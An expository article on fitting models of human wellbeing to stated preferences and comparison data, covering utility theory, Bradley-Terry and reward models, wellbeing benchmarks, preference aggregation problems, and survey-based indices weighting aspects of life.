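# Learning models of human wellbeing from stated preferences and correcting for cognitive bias

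## What a model of wellbeing is and what it is learned from

A model of wellbeing is a rule that takes a description of a situation, a life or an outcome and returns a number meant to indicate how good it is for the person concerned. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so modelers fit these models to something they can record, most often what people say they prefer. Those answers can be mistaken, can change from one week to the next, and can reflect concerns other than the speaker's own good. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on how to learn what is good for a person from such answers.

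Wellbeing, or welfare, means how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a charitable donation to separate what is good for someone from what is good in other ways. The donation may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether giving it is good for the donor is an open question.

### One choice, several questions

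A researcher might record many different things about a single choice, such as one between two jobs. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described two jobs that differed mainly in pay, hours and sleep. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only around 6 hours of sleep. The researchers asked people which job they thought they would choose. They also asked which job would be better for them, in one of three wordings: which would make them more satisfied with life, give them a happier life as a whole, or make them feel happier during a typical week.

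Among 425 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 87 percent said they would choose the job they expected to be better off in. Another 12 percent expected to be better off in the job with more sleep but would choose the one with more money, while only 1 percent did the reverse. Careless answering would have produced mismatches in both directions about equally. The same imbalance appeared in a national telephone sample (7 percent against 1) and among Cornell students (23 percent against 1, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness). As a check, the researchers also asked students to imagine a supermarket offering them a free apple or orange, a choice where only enjoyment should matter. Mismatches fell to 5 percent and were no more common in one direction than the other.

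Across all the scenarios, people's choices agreed with their happiness predictions 83 percent of the time, so predicted happiness is a good guide to choice but not a substitute for it. Benjamin and colleagues found that in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. A model fitted to the choices will therefore put more weight on income than one fitted to the same people's happiness predictions.

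The answers about choosing are *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they prefer or would choose when their answer has no consequences for them. If the researchers had observed which job people took, they could have inferred a *revealed preference*. Economists usually trust real choices more because people have to live with their mistakes. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family can lead people to choose something other than what they prefer, so asking people may work better in such cases.

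An *idealised preference* is what a person would prefer if informed and reasoning well. In the *Preferences* chapter of *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) requires perfect information and perfect judgement. Of the two jobs, a person's idealised preference is for the one she would pick if she knew what a year of six-hour nights would do to her and gave that knowledge its proper weight. Nobody can observe such a preference, so researchers have to estimate it. Respondents to the Denver questionnaire also said which job they would *want* themselves to choose, which is a modest step towards such an estimate.

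*Self-reported wellbeing* is a person's own rating of their happiness, satisfaction or some other aspect of their life. A standard survey question is how satisfied you are, all things considered, with your life as a whole these days. Someone two years into the well-paid job can answer that from experience, whereas the people in Denver had to predict how satisfied they would be, and some of them may have predicted badly. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly high-income countries that writes guidelines for national statistical offices, distinguishes three components of subjective wellbeing: a person's considered evaluation of their life, their feelings at a given moment, and their sense that what they do is worthwhile and that they are living well. These components can differ within one person, so someone on $140,000 who is tired and irritable may still rate their life as a whole highly.

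### Three theories of what the number should measure

Which of these answers a model should fit depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort views of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them.

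Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, the simplest kind, values a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. A correct model of the two jobs would add up the groggy mornings in one, the money worries in the other, and whatever enjoyment each made possible. On this view, a stated preference is only evidence of wellbeing, and it is only as reliable as the person's ability to predict how they will feel. John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures can be better in kind as well as in amount, and he proposed to identify the better kinds from the choices of people who had experienced both. So even a hedonist might fit a model partly to preferences, though only to those of people with the relevant experience.

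For a desire theorist, a model of wellbeing is correct when it ranks the jobs by how far each would satisfy the person's desires. Part of the appeal comes from Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that could give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life. If you want to write a great novel, the machine will give you the experience of writing one, but you will not have written it, and many people conclude that you would be missing something. Economists adopted the view for more practical reasons. Pleasures and pains are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, so economists began to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many desire theorists count only informed desires, those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, which brings their view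 close to idealised preference. Whether satisfying preferences, informed or not, makes people better off at all has long been disputed.

An objective-list theorist wants the model to include friendship, knowledge and the other goods on the list, with weights that are not simply the person's own. If the unusual hours of the well-paid job cut someone off from their friends, the model should give the job a lower score, even if the person does not mind. Critics find this élitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. A model built on that theory would need both the list and the survey.

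*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes the three-way division for leaving out theories that treat wellbeing as a relation between a person and their own life, such as being satisfied with it or endorsing it. The omission is awkward for anyone building models, since life satisfaction is what official surveys measure most consistently.

A modeller can often put off choosing between the theories. For the 87 percent in Denver whose answers matched, a model of happiness and a model of preference would recommend the same job. The two models would recommend different jobs for the other 13 percent, and more polling on the same two questions could not show which recommendation was right.

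### What the numbers mean

A *utility function* assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options ranked higher. In the simplest kind, an *ordinal* utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers the job with more sleep, a modeller may assign 1 to it and 0 to the other job, or 900 and 3. In symbols, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. For any finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options (ties are allowed), and transitive if liking A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, implies liking A at least as much as C.

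Ordinal numbers can't be meaningfully averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first is between options numbered 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and the second is between options numbered 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. Relabeling the 5 as 10 keeps the four options in the same order, so the new numbers describe the same preferences equally well, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better than the first.

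A model that has to deal with risk, or with totals over time, needs a *cardinal* utility function, in which the distances between numbers mean something as well. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure those distances with lotteries. Add two more jobs to the example: a bad one with $80,000 and six hours of sleep, and an excellent one with $140,000 and 7.5 hours. Set the bad job at 0 and the excellent one at 1. Then offer the person a choice between the original $80,000 job with good sleep, for certain, and a lottery that gives the excellent job with probability p and the bad one otherwise. Vary p until they are indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, the utility of the certain job is

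u = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

If the same procedure puts the original $140,000 job at 0.6, the person prefers the job with more sleep by 15 percent of the distance between the worst option and the best. The calculation assumes that people value a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results, but people's answers do not always fit that assumption.

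The modeller chose the 0 and the 1 arbitrarily. If the modeller had assigned 1 to the bad job and 5 to the excellent one, the job with more sleep would have a utility of 4, and the person's preferences would be the same. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A job with utility 0.8 is not twice as good as one with utility 0.4, for the same reason that 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

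A meaningful zero requires an extra assumption about which option should be assigned the value zero. For wellbeing, one candidate is having no life at all. Philosophers speak of lives so bad that they are worse for the person than no life, and it is natural to call the wellbeing in such lives negative. Health economists use a related convention, giving death the value 0 and full health the value 1. But these are decisions about what the scale should mean, and the modeller cannot infer them from anyone's ranking of jobs.

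There is also no common unit for comparing utility between people. Two people would have the same utility function if they ranked all four jobs identically and gave the same answer to every lottery question, even if one found the whole range pleasant and the other found it close to unbearable. Determining which of them gains more from a better job requires something besides their preferences.

### What counts as a bias

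A *cognitive bias* is a systematic, predictable departure of judgement from a stated standard of correct judgement. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* defends a similar account of bias in general, from loaded coins to partial judges. Bias differs from random error in being systematic, so a referee whose wrong calls favour the home team is biased, while one whose wrong calls fall either way by chance is incompetent. The reviewer objects that the account covers too much, because a referee who makes the same wrong call every time, against both teams alike, departs from the rules systematically but seems merely bad at the job. For someone fitting a model, this is mostly a disagreement about terminology, because consistent errors, whatever they are called, do not cancel out over many answers as random errors tend to.

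Whether a choice is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. If the standard is the person's own happiness, the 12 percent in Denver who expected to be better off with more sleep but chose the money are making a systematic error. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Christopher Hsee, who interpreted similar gaps as evidence that people deciding between options give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that look like sensible reasons, such as the size of a payoff. Benjamin and colleagues offer another possibility. In their student surveys, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped to explain choices, beyond the student's own expected happiness. By a standard that includes those things, a person who takes the $140,000 may be choosing well. The two answers alone do not show that anything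 went wrong, so a researcher who "corrected" the choice would be relying on a theory of welfare.

### Who builds these models

National statistical offices collect much of the data. By 2023, close to 90 percent of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and the OECD now recommends a short core set of questions about satisfaction, whether people feel the things they do are worthwhile, and pain. Governments use the results to follow trends and to supplement cost-benefit analysis.

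Health agencies need a number for quality of life so that they can compare treatments for different illnesses. NICE, the British body that judges which treatments are worth their cost to the health service, uses a model called a value set to turn patients' answers to a short questionnaire into a single utility value (NICE, 2026). In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan et al. (2026) fitted the newest value set to 1,200 interviews with members of the public about 102 states of health. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that NICE had adopted the new method by August.

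Recommender systems, which decide what a user sees next in a feed or a video app, learn largely from revealed preference in the form of clicks and viewing time. The companies that run them often use the result as a model of wellbeing, though few would describe it that way.

Developers of AI systems ask people to compare a system's outputs, fit a utility function to the comparisons, and train the system to score highly on that function. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that researchers who try to learn those preferences often assume a theory of rational choice from revealed preference economics.

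## Learning a utility function from comparisons

Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance in utility between two options by asking how much risk a person would accept. Most people who fit utility functions today infer it from how often people prefer one option to the other. If 55 percent of people would rather go for a walk than watch a film, and 95 percent would rather go for a walk than clear out the garage, then watching a film is probably closer in utility to going for a walk than clearing out the garage is. A random utility model uses these percentages to estimate the distances.

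### The random utility model

In a random utility model each option has a fixed utility, but a person comparing two options misjudges both of them a little and picks whichever then looks better. So A wins when

u(A) + error in A > u(B) + error in B,

or, rearranging, when the error in B minus the error in A is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The errors stand for anything that varies from one answer to the next, such as a mood or a misread word. A bigger gap in utility takes a bigger error to reverse, so the better option wins more often.

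To get a probability out of this, the modeller has to assume a shape for the errors. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, name two assumptions as the most widely used. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model the difference between the two errors follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. In the Bradley-Terry model it follows the logistic distribution, which looks much the same but leads to a simpler formula:

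P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of β(u(A) − u(B)). It equals 1/2 when the two options have the same utility and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably choices follow utility. If A's utility is higher by 1, people choose A 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. When β is 0, they choose each option half the time, whatever the utilities.

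The answers depend only on β multiplied by the gap in utility between the two options. A careful person who finds the options nearly equal can therefore answer just like a careless person who finds them far apart. Modellers usually set β to 1 for everyone, so differences in care appear as differences in utility, although some vary β to correct for bias.

### From percentages to utilities

With β at 1, turning the formula around gives the gap in utility from the share P of people who choose A:

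u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose people choose a walk with friends over a film at home 73 percent of the time, and the film over an afternoon clearing out the garage 88 percent of the time. The gap in utility between the walk and the film is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and the gap between the film and the garage is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If the garage is set at 0, the film is at about 2 and the walk at about 3. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the walk over the garage about 95 percent of the time, although nobody has compared them. If a survey found 80 percent instead, no three numbers would fit all the answers, and the modeller would have to choose the numbers that fit best.

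The formula contains only differences, so putting the garage at 100, the film at 102 and the walk at 103 would give the same predictions. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether an afternoon in the garage is good or bad for anyone, only that it is worse than the film.

With thousands of options a modeller can't solve for the gaps one at a time, and instead searches for the utilities that minimise the *cross-entropy loss*. For a single answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the model gives A a 73 percent chance and the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. When a share p of people choose A and the model's gap is d, the average loss is

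L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)),

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted share equals the actual one.

The procedure fails when answers are unanimous. If everyone prefers A, then p is 1 and the slope is negative everywhere, so a larger gap always fits better and the search never reaches a minimum. For example, the loss is about 0.007 at a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) deals with this by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared utilities, where the modeller chooses λ. With the penalty there is a best gap, but its size depends on λ. For two options and a unanimous preference, the fitted gap is about 2.1 if λ is 0.1 and about 3.9 if λ is 0.01.

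This matters for wellbeing because people can agree completely about something that hardly affects them. Nearly everyone would rather win $101,000 than $100,000, and have a cold than cancer. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same gap, although the difference in wellbeing is far larger in the second. A gap in a Bradley-Terry model measures how consistently people choose. It measures how much better off they would be only if they make more mistakes about small differences than about large ones, in the way the model assumes.

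### Training a network on pairs

So far each option has had its own number, so an option that nobody has compared can't be scored. A neural network can score new options because it calculates the number from a description. During training, the network reads the two scenarios in a pair separately and outputs a number for each. The training program subtracts one number from the other, applies the logistic function, and computes the loss. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the preferred scenario scores higher and the other lower. The adjustment is larger when the network had the order wrong and tiny when it already scored the preferred scenario much higher. After training on many pairs, the network can score a single scenario by itself.

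*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) used this method to train language models to predict how pleasant a situation is. The task was the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the viewpoint of a typical person from the United States. In one pair, the narrator goes on a first date, and her mother insists either on getting texts during it or on coming along. Other workers then ranked the pairs again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

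In 2020, the best model ranked 81.9 percent of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. On a harder set, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial cues, it ranked 67.4 percent correctly. Some of the utilities were odd. One of the other models gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It also gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a utility of 11.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies about 98 percent of people would prefer to win the smaller sum.

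Two years later, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, applied the same loss to video. Their dataset, Video to Valence, has 26,670 silent clips averaging 14 seconds. For each pair of clips, nine annotators judged which was more pleasant to watch, and the researchers kept the pair only if at least eight agreed. They chose comparisons partly because annotators agreed far more on these judgements than on which emotions a clip made them feel.

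The best model ranked 86.7 percent of pairs correctly, but only 63.4 percent without earlier training on recognising human actions. It put 44.6 percent of lists of three or four clips in exactly the right order, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The clips in the lists must have been harder to tell apart than those in an average pair. A list of four has three neighbouring pairs, so a model that got 13.3 percent of those pairs wrong would still order at least 60 percent of lists correctly.

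Both sets of results are now out of date, because general-purpose language models can do such tasks without special training. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), since updated to include models released in 2026, tested 13 models with downloadable weights on the ETHICS scenarios, without giving them worked examples. It reports a weighted F1 score of 0.87 on the English utilitarianism pairs. This measure is close to accuracy when the two answers are about equally common. But the prompt asked which option was right by the standard of the greatest overall wellbeing, rather than which was more pleasant, so the score is not strictly comparable with the 81.9 percent from 2020.

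Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, built a Japanese counterpart, in which one pair contrasts dry air that dries a futon with dry air that makes a person thirsty. Given eight examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked 93.4 percent of the pairs correctly. Smaller models scored between 53 and 68 percent on the same pairs.

### What clear-cut pairs leave out

A model can do very well on these tasks and still have learned little about the comparisons that matter most in a decision, because ETHICS and Video to Valence removed pairs on which people disagreed as much as they do about the two jobs in Denver. The remaining pairs are easier, such as whether to bring your mother on a date, and people rarely need advice on those.

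Removing comparisons on which people disagree also damages the fit, because the amount of disagreement determines the distances between utilities. A 73 percent majority implies a gap of 1, whereas unanimity implies only that the gap is large. Video to Valence records both an 8–1 vote and a 9–0 vote simply as a win. A network trained on such labels can learn the order of the scenarios well, but their spacing depends mostly on the network's design and when training stopped. This may be why a model could rank most pairs correctly and still put $100,000 so far above $101,101.

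Close calls are common in comparison data unless researchers filter them out. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users (2026)*, two people and an AI judge labelled the same 204 comparisons, each concerning a particular student and question. The two people agreed 82 percent of the time on the comparisons where the judge was most confident, but only 55 percent of the time on those that were hardest for the judge, barely better than chance. Two more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the human raters only about one percentage point more often than the original judge did, a difference that chance could explain.

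Some disagreement comes from carelessness or ambiguous wording, but some arises because different things are good for different people. When Takeshita and Rzepka asked crowdworkers to check the labels on the Japanese wellbeing pairs, the workers' agreement had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.59 and 0.78 for the other parts of the dataset, such as fairness and duties. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low figure to wellbeing being subjective, since the workers applied their own conceptions of it. They excluded the pairs on which the workers had split, so GPT-4o's 93.4 percent applies only to the remaining pairs.

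Pooling many people's answers can produce a stable ranking even when individuals disagree. In *UtilityBench* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to combine judgements of how bad potential harms would be. Individual annotators often disagreed, but as more human judgements were added, the pooled human ranking moved closer to a pooled ranking from language models. Such a ranking is useful for comparing harms across a population, but it doesn't show how bad a given harm would be for a person with unusual needs. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against treating their labels as accurate for individuals or across cultures.

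The last omission is every good besides pleasantness. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) object that a test of pleasantness covers only hedonism, although many utilitarians hold other views of wellbeing. On such a test, the groggy mornings of the $140,000 job count against it, but the sense of purpose that some of Benjamin's students cared about counts only if it feels pleasant. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, also relabelled 100 of the utilitarianism pairs. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19 percent and thought that 17 percent needed more context to answer. If their sample is typical, a model that always agreed with the two philosophers would score about 81 percent on ETHICS, slightly below the best model of 2020. Scores much above that show that a model predicts the crowdworkers' answers well, but they may not show anything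 more.

### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs, uses the same mathematics. Developers call the utility function a *reward model*. It outputs one number for any prompt and response, and developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss.

Researchers fit reward models to comparisons of chatbot responses instead of life scenarios. The raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not how it would affect their own lives, so a reward model is a model of wellbeing only to the extent that those judgements track someone's wellbeing. But the fitting procedure is the same, so what researchers have proved about reward models also applies to models of wellbeing fitted to comparisons.

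### One function for a divided population

Suppose that 60 percent of people are better off with A by 1 unit, and 40 percent are better off with B by 10 units. If everyone reliably picks what is better for them, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The fitted gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 in favour of A. But A's average advantage over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so people are on average better off with B. More data would not help. If the 40 percent preferred B by only 1 unit, they would give exactly the same answers, and A would be better on average by 0.2. No method that sees only the answers can be right about both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this: even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always recover the order of options by average utility.

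Less reliable choices would help here. If everyone made errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with β = 1, the people who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73 percent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost always pick B. A would win about 44 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted model would assign B the higher utility. Errors help because their frequency depends on how much people care, and that information is lost when people choose perfectly.

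Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms students who depend on such grants. The hidden context here is the customer's income, but it can also be the instructions a rater was following or an error of judgement.

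They also prove that if the pairs in such data are a uniformly random sample, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins. This ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of comparisons with B and 60 percent with C, for an average of 60 percent. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. The model therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C in the survey, the model would have put A first, so adding an option that everyone likes less than B changes the ranking of A and B without providing any new information about how people compare them. Rules of this kind can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

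Under mild conditions, the model does rank options by average utility if hidden context makes people's utilities vary around the average independently for each option and with the same spread. This assumption is plausible for random slips of judgement, but it fails for the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to some people and barely at all to others.

Average utility is not obviously the right target, however, because calculating it requires a common unit of utility between people, which preferences alone do not supply. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving those with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Their criticism of ordinary preference learning does not depend on whether average utility is the right target, because a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled answers has, usually unknowingly, chosen a voting rule either way.

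Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, has the network output a range of possible utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the probability that A wins is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer trains the network by minimising minus the logarithm of this probability, much as before. An option that wins and loses unpredictably gets a wide range.

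The researchers tried the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the models were not given the criterion used for each pair. The share of the variation in utility that the visible text accounts for (r²) was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined value showed that the method could detect the effect of the missing criterion.

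They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. A second distributional version, which gives probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels, initially did so for 32.1 percent. When they scored each response by the bottom 1 percent of its range, the figure fell to 13.4 percent. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was still 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

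For wellbeing, this is more useful for detecting a problem than for solving it. In the 60/40 example, the formula above must give A a 60 percent chance of winning, so A still has the higher mean. When the range is wide, the modeller needs to find out who disagrees and why, because the range alone does not show whether the cause is a divided population or a confusing question.

Another response is to keep track of who gave each answer. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a developer who can collect only a few human answers and has an AI system guess the rest from people's profiles. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. The method collects human answers where they would most improve the data, with extra weight on people whose preferences the guesses represent badly and on any group the developer wants to prioritise. In tests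 on simulated people with synthetic preferences, using true answers for 20 percent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in predictive performance between training on guesses alone and training on true answers alone. The method lets the developer decide explicitly how to weight people, whereas pooling leaves the weighting to the Borda count.

### How many comparisons are enough

Most proven results about how much data is needed apply to *linear* utility functions, which multiply each feature of an option by a weight and add up the results. A linear model of a job might have one weight for pay and another for sleep. Ge and colleagues distinguish the goal of predicting which option people prefer from the goal of recovering the weights.

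Prediction is easy when the answers contain no errors. To get at most a fraction ε of new comparisons wrong, with probability at least 1 − δ, a modeller needs a number of comparisons proportional to at most

(m + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where m is the number of features. Doubling the features roughly doubles the data. With errors of the Bradley-Terry kind, the worst case is far more demanding, because the number can grow exponentially in 1/ε. That happens when the options in every pair are nearly tied, so that each answer is close to a coin toss. If the pairs are reasonably varied, the number of comparisons needed grows much more slowly.

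Even perfect answers may not be enough to recover the weights. If one job in every pair has both higher pay and more sleep, everyone will choose it, and no number of such answers will let us work out how much pay is worth an hour of sleep. Errors can again help, because when people follow the Bradley-Terry model, we can estimate the difference in utility between two options from how often people choose the worse one. If the pairs also vary in every feature, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(m/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. But this depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

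A modeller who can choose the questions does much better. Each answer about a trade-off between features rules out some of the possible weights, so the modeller can pick the next question to roughly halve the remaining possibilities. Ge and colleagues show that, with error-free answers, this takes a number of questions proportional to m log(√m/ε), where ε is now the largest acceptable error in the weights. For ten features and an error of 0.01, that comes to about 80 questions, up to a constant factor. If people make mistakes, the modeller can ask each question several times and use the majority answer. Trade-offs that people find nearly equal need the most repetition.

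## Estimating what matters in a life from stated trade-offs

The linear utility functions that Ge and colleagues studied give each feature of an option a fixed weight. Economists have applied the same idea to whole lives, with features such as health, family, freedom and happiness. They call these features *aspects* of wellbeing and estimate their weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical options that differ in only a few aspects.

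### An index of wellbeing

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) bases its method on how statisticians measure a country's real consumption. They multiply the quantity of each good by its price in a base year and add up the results. Prices can serve as weights because shoppers adjust what they buy until an extra dollar's worth of rice is worth as much to them as an extra dollar's worth of train travel. Freedom and family relationships have no market prices, so their weights have to come from a survey.

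The weight of an aspect is its *marginal utility*, the amount by which utility rises when the aspect improves by one unit and nothing else changes. If M_j is the marginal utility of aspect j and Δw_j is the change in its level, then the change in wellbeing is

Δu ≈ M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + … + M_JΔw_J.

Take a woman who rates her health at 60 and her free time at 40, both out of 100, and suppose that her weights are 3 for health and 1 for free time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If a new job gives her 2 more points of health but costs her 4 points of free time, her index changes by

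3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2,

so she is slightly better off.

The formula holds only for small changes, because the weights depend on how much of each aspect a person already has. Suppose the woman's utility is 180 ln(health) + 40 ln(free time), which gives the weights 3 and 1 at her present levels. The new job then raises her utility by 1.7, close to the index's increase of 2. But a job that raised her health to 80 and cut her free time to 5 would raise the index by 25 and lower her utility by 31, because free time becomes much more valuable to her when she has hardly any.

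As long as people prefer balanced combinations of aspects to lopsided ones, a fall in the index means that the person is worse off, however large the change. After a large rise, she could be better or worse off. Surveying her again can sometimes show which. If going back to her old life would lower the index under her new weights, the change was an improvement.

### Personal decisions and votes

Benjamin and colleagues compiled a list of 136 aspects from works of philosophy, psychology and economics, and added some of their own. For instance, they split religion into 15 aspects that nonreligious people may also value, such as having people around you who share your beliefs and interests. In December 2011 they recruited American adults online and based their main results on the 4,608 who spent at least eight minutes on the survey. The sample was diverse but not representative.

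In each scenario, people chose between two options with different consequences over the next four years. A table showed which option would be "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher on each of two to six aspects, and people were asked to assume that everything else was equal. The researchers picked the aspects and the differences at random so that they could separate each aspect's influence on the choice with a regression. A weight of 0.46 means switching an aspect from much higher in one option to much higher in the other moves the average answer by 46 percent of the response scale.

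Each person made eleven personal decisions and cast five votes on national policies that would affect everyone in the same way. The table below gives some of the weights, with each aspect's rank among the 108 that appeared in both settings.

| Aspect | Personal weight (rank) | Policy weight (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 0.46 (1) | 0.33 (3) |
| Your health | 0.42 (3) | 0.29 (6) |
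| Being a good, moral person | 0.40 (4) | 0.35 (2) |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 (9) | 0.35 (1) |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 (11) | 0.18 (53) |
| Making a difference to other people | 0.29 (18) | 0.32 (4) |

How happy you feel, a standard survey question, ranked only 39th in personal decisions. People gave more weight to freedoms and protection from mistreatment in votes than in personal decisions. Avoiding emotional abuse rose from 68th to 16th, and freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which nobody can obtain by a personal decision, had the highest weight of all (0.39). Benjamin and colleagues suggest that voters favour freedoms because they let other people choose for themselves.

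A government that wants to measure wellbeing therefore has to decide whether to use the weights from people's personal decisions or those from their votes. The personal weights seem closer to what is good for the person answering, since a vote can also express a view about justice. Liberals and conservatives also gave broadly similar weights in personal decisions but differed more in votes, where the condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first for liberals and 113th for conservatives.

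### Trade-offs in points

Readers can differ on how big a change words such as "slightly" describe. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used numbers instead in *What Do People Want?*. In 2022, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated their own level of various aspects from 0 to 100. They then chose between changes from those levels, such as 4 more points of one aspect, from 58 to 62, or 5 more points of another. The changes were 1 to 8 points, small enough for the index formula to be plausible.

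Someone who made no mistakes would choose A whenever M_AΔw_A is greater than M_BΔw_B. With random errors, the probability of choosing A is

Φ((ln(M_A/M_B) + ln(Δw_A/Δw_B)) / σ),

with Φ as before and σ now standing for the size of the person's errors. Suppose a point of A is worth twice as much to someone as a point of B, and σ is 1. She chooses A 76 percent of the time when both changes are the same size, half the time when B offers twice as many points, and 8 percent of the time when B offers eight times as many.

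Because the number of points varies, a modeller can tell a careless person from one who is nearly indifferent. The modeller can work out the ratio of a person's weights from the ratio of points at which she switches from A to B, and σ from how abruptly she switches.

In the paper's first abstract, from May 2025, Benjamin and colleagues counted more than a million choices by 3,358 people. Even then, their main estimates used only 574,282 of those choices, made by the 896 people who had answered questions about all 126 aspects in the analysis. In the latest abstract, they count only this smaller group.

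In the May 2025 estimates, parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Other aspects of family wellbeing, financial security and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, but life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average. Social status, feeling generous, and public goods such as being able to trust the nation's courts ranked near the bottom.

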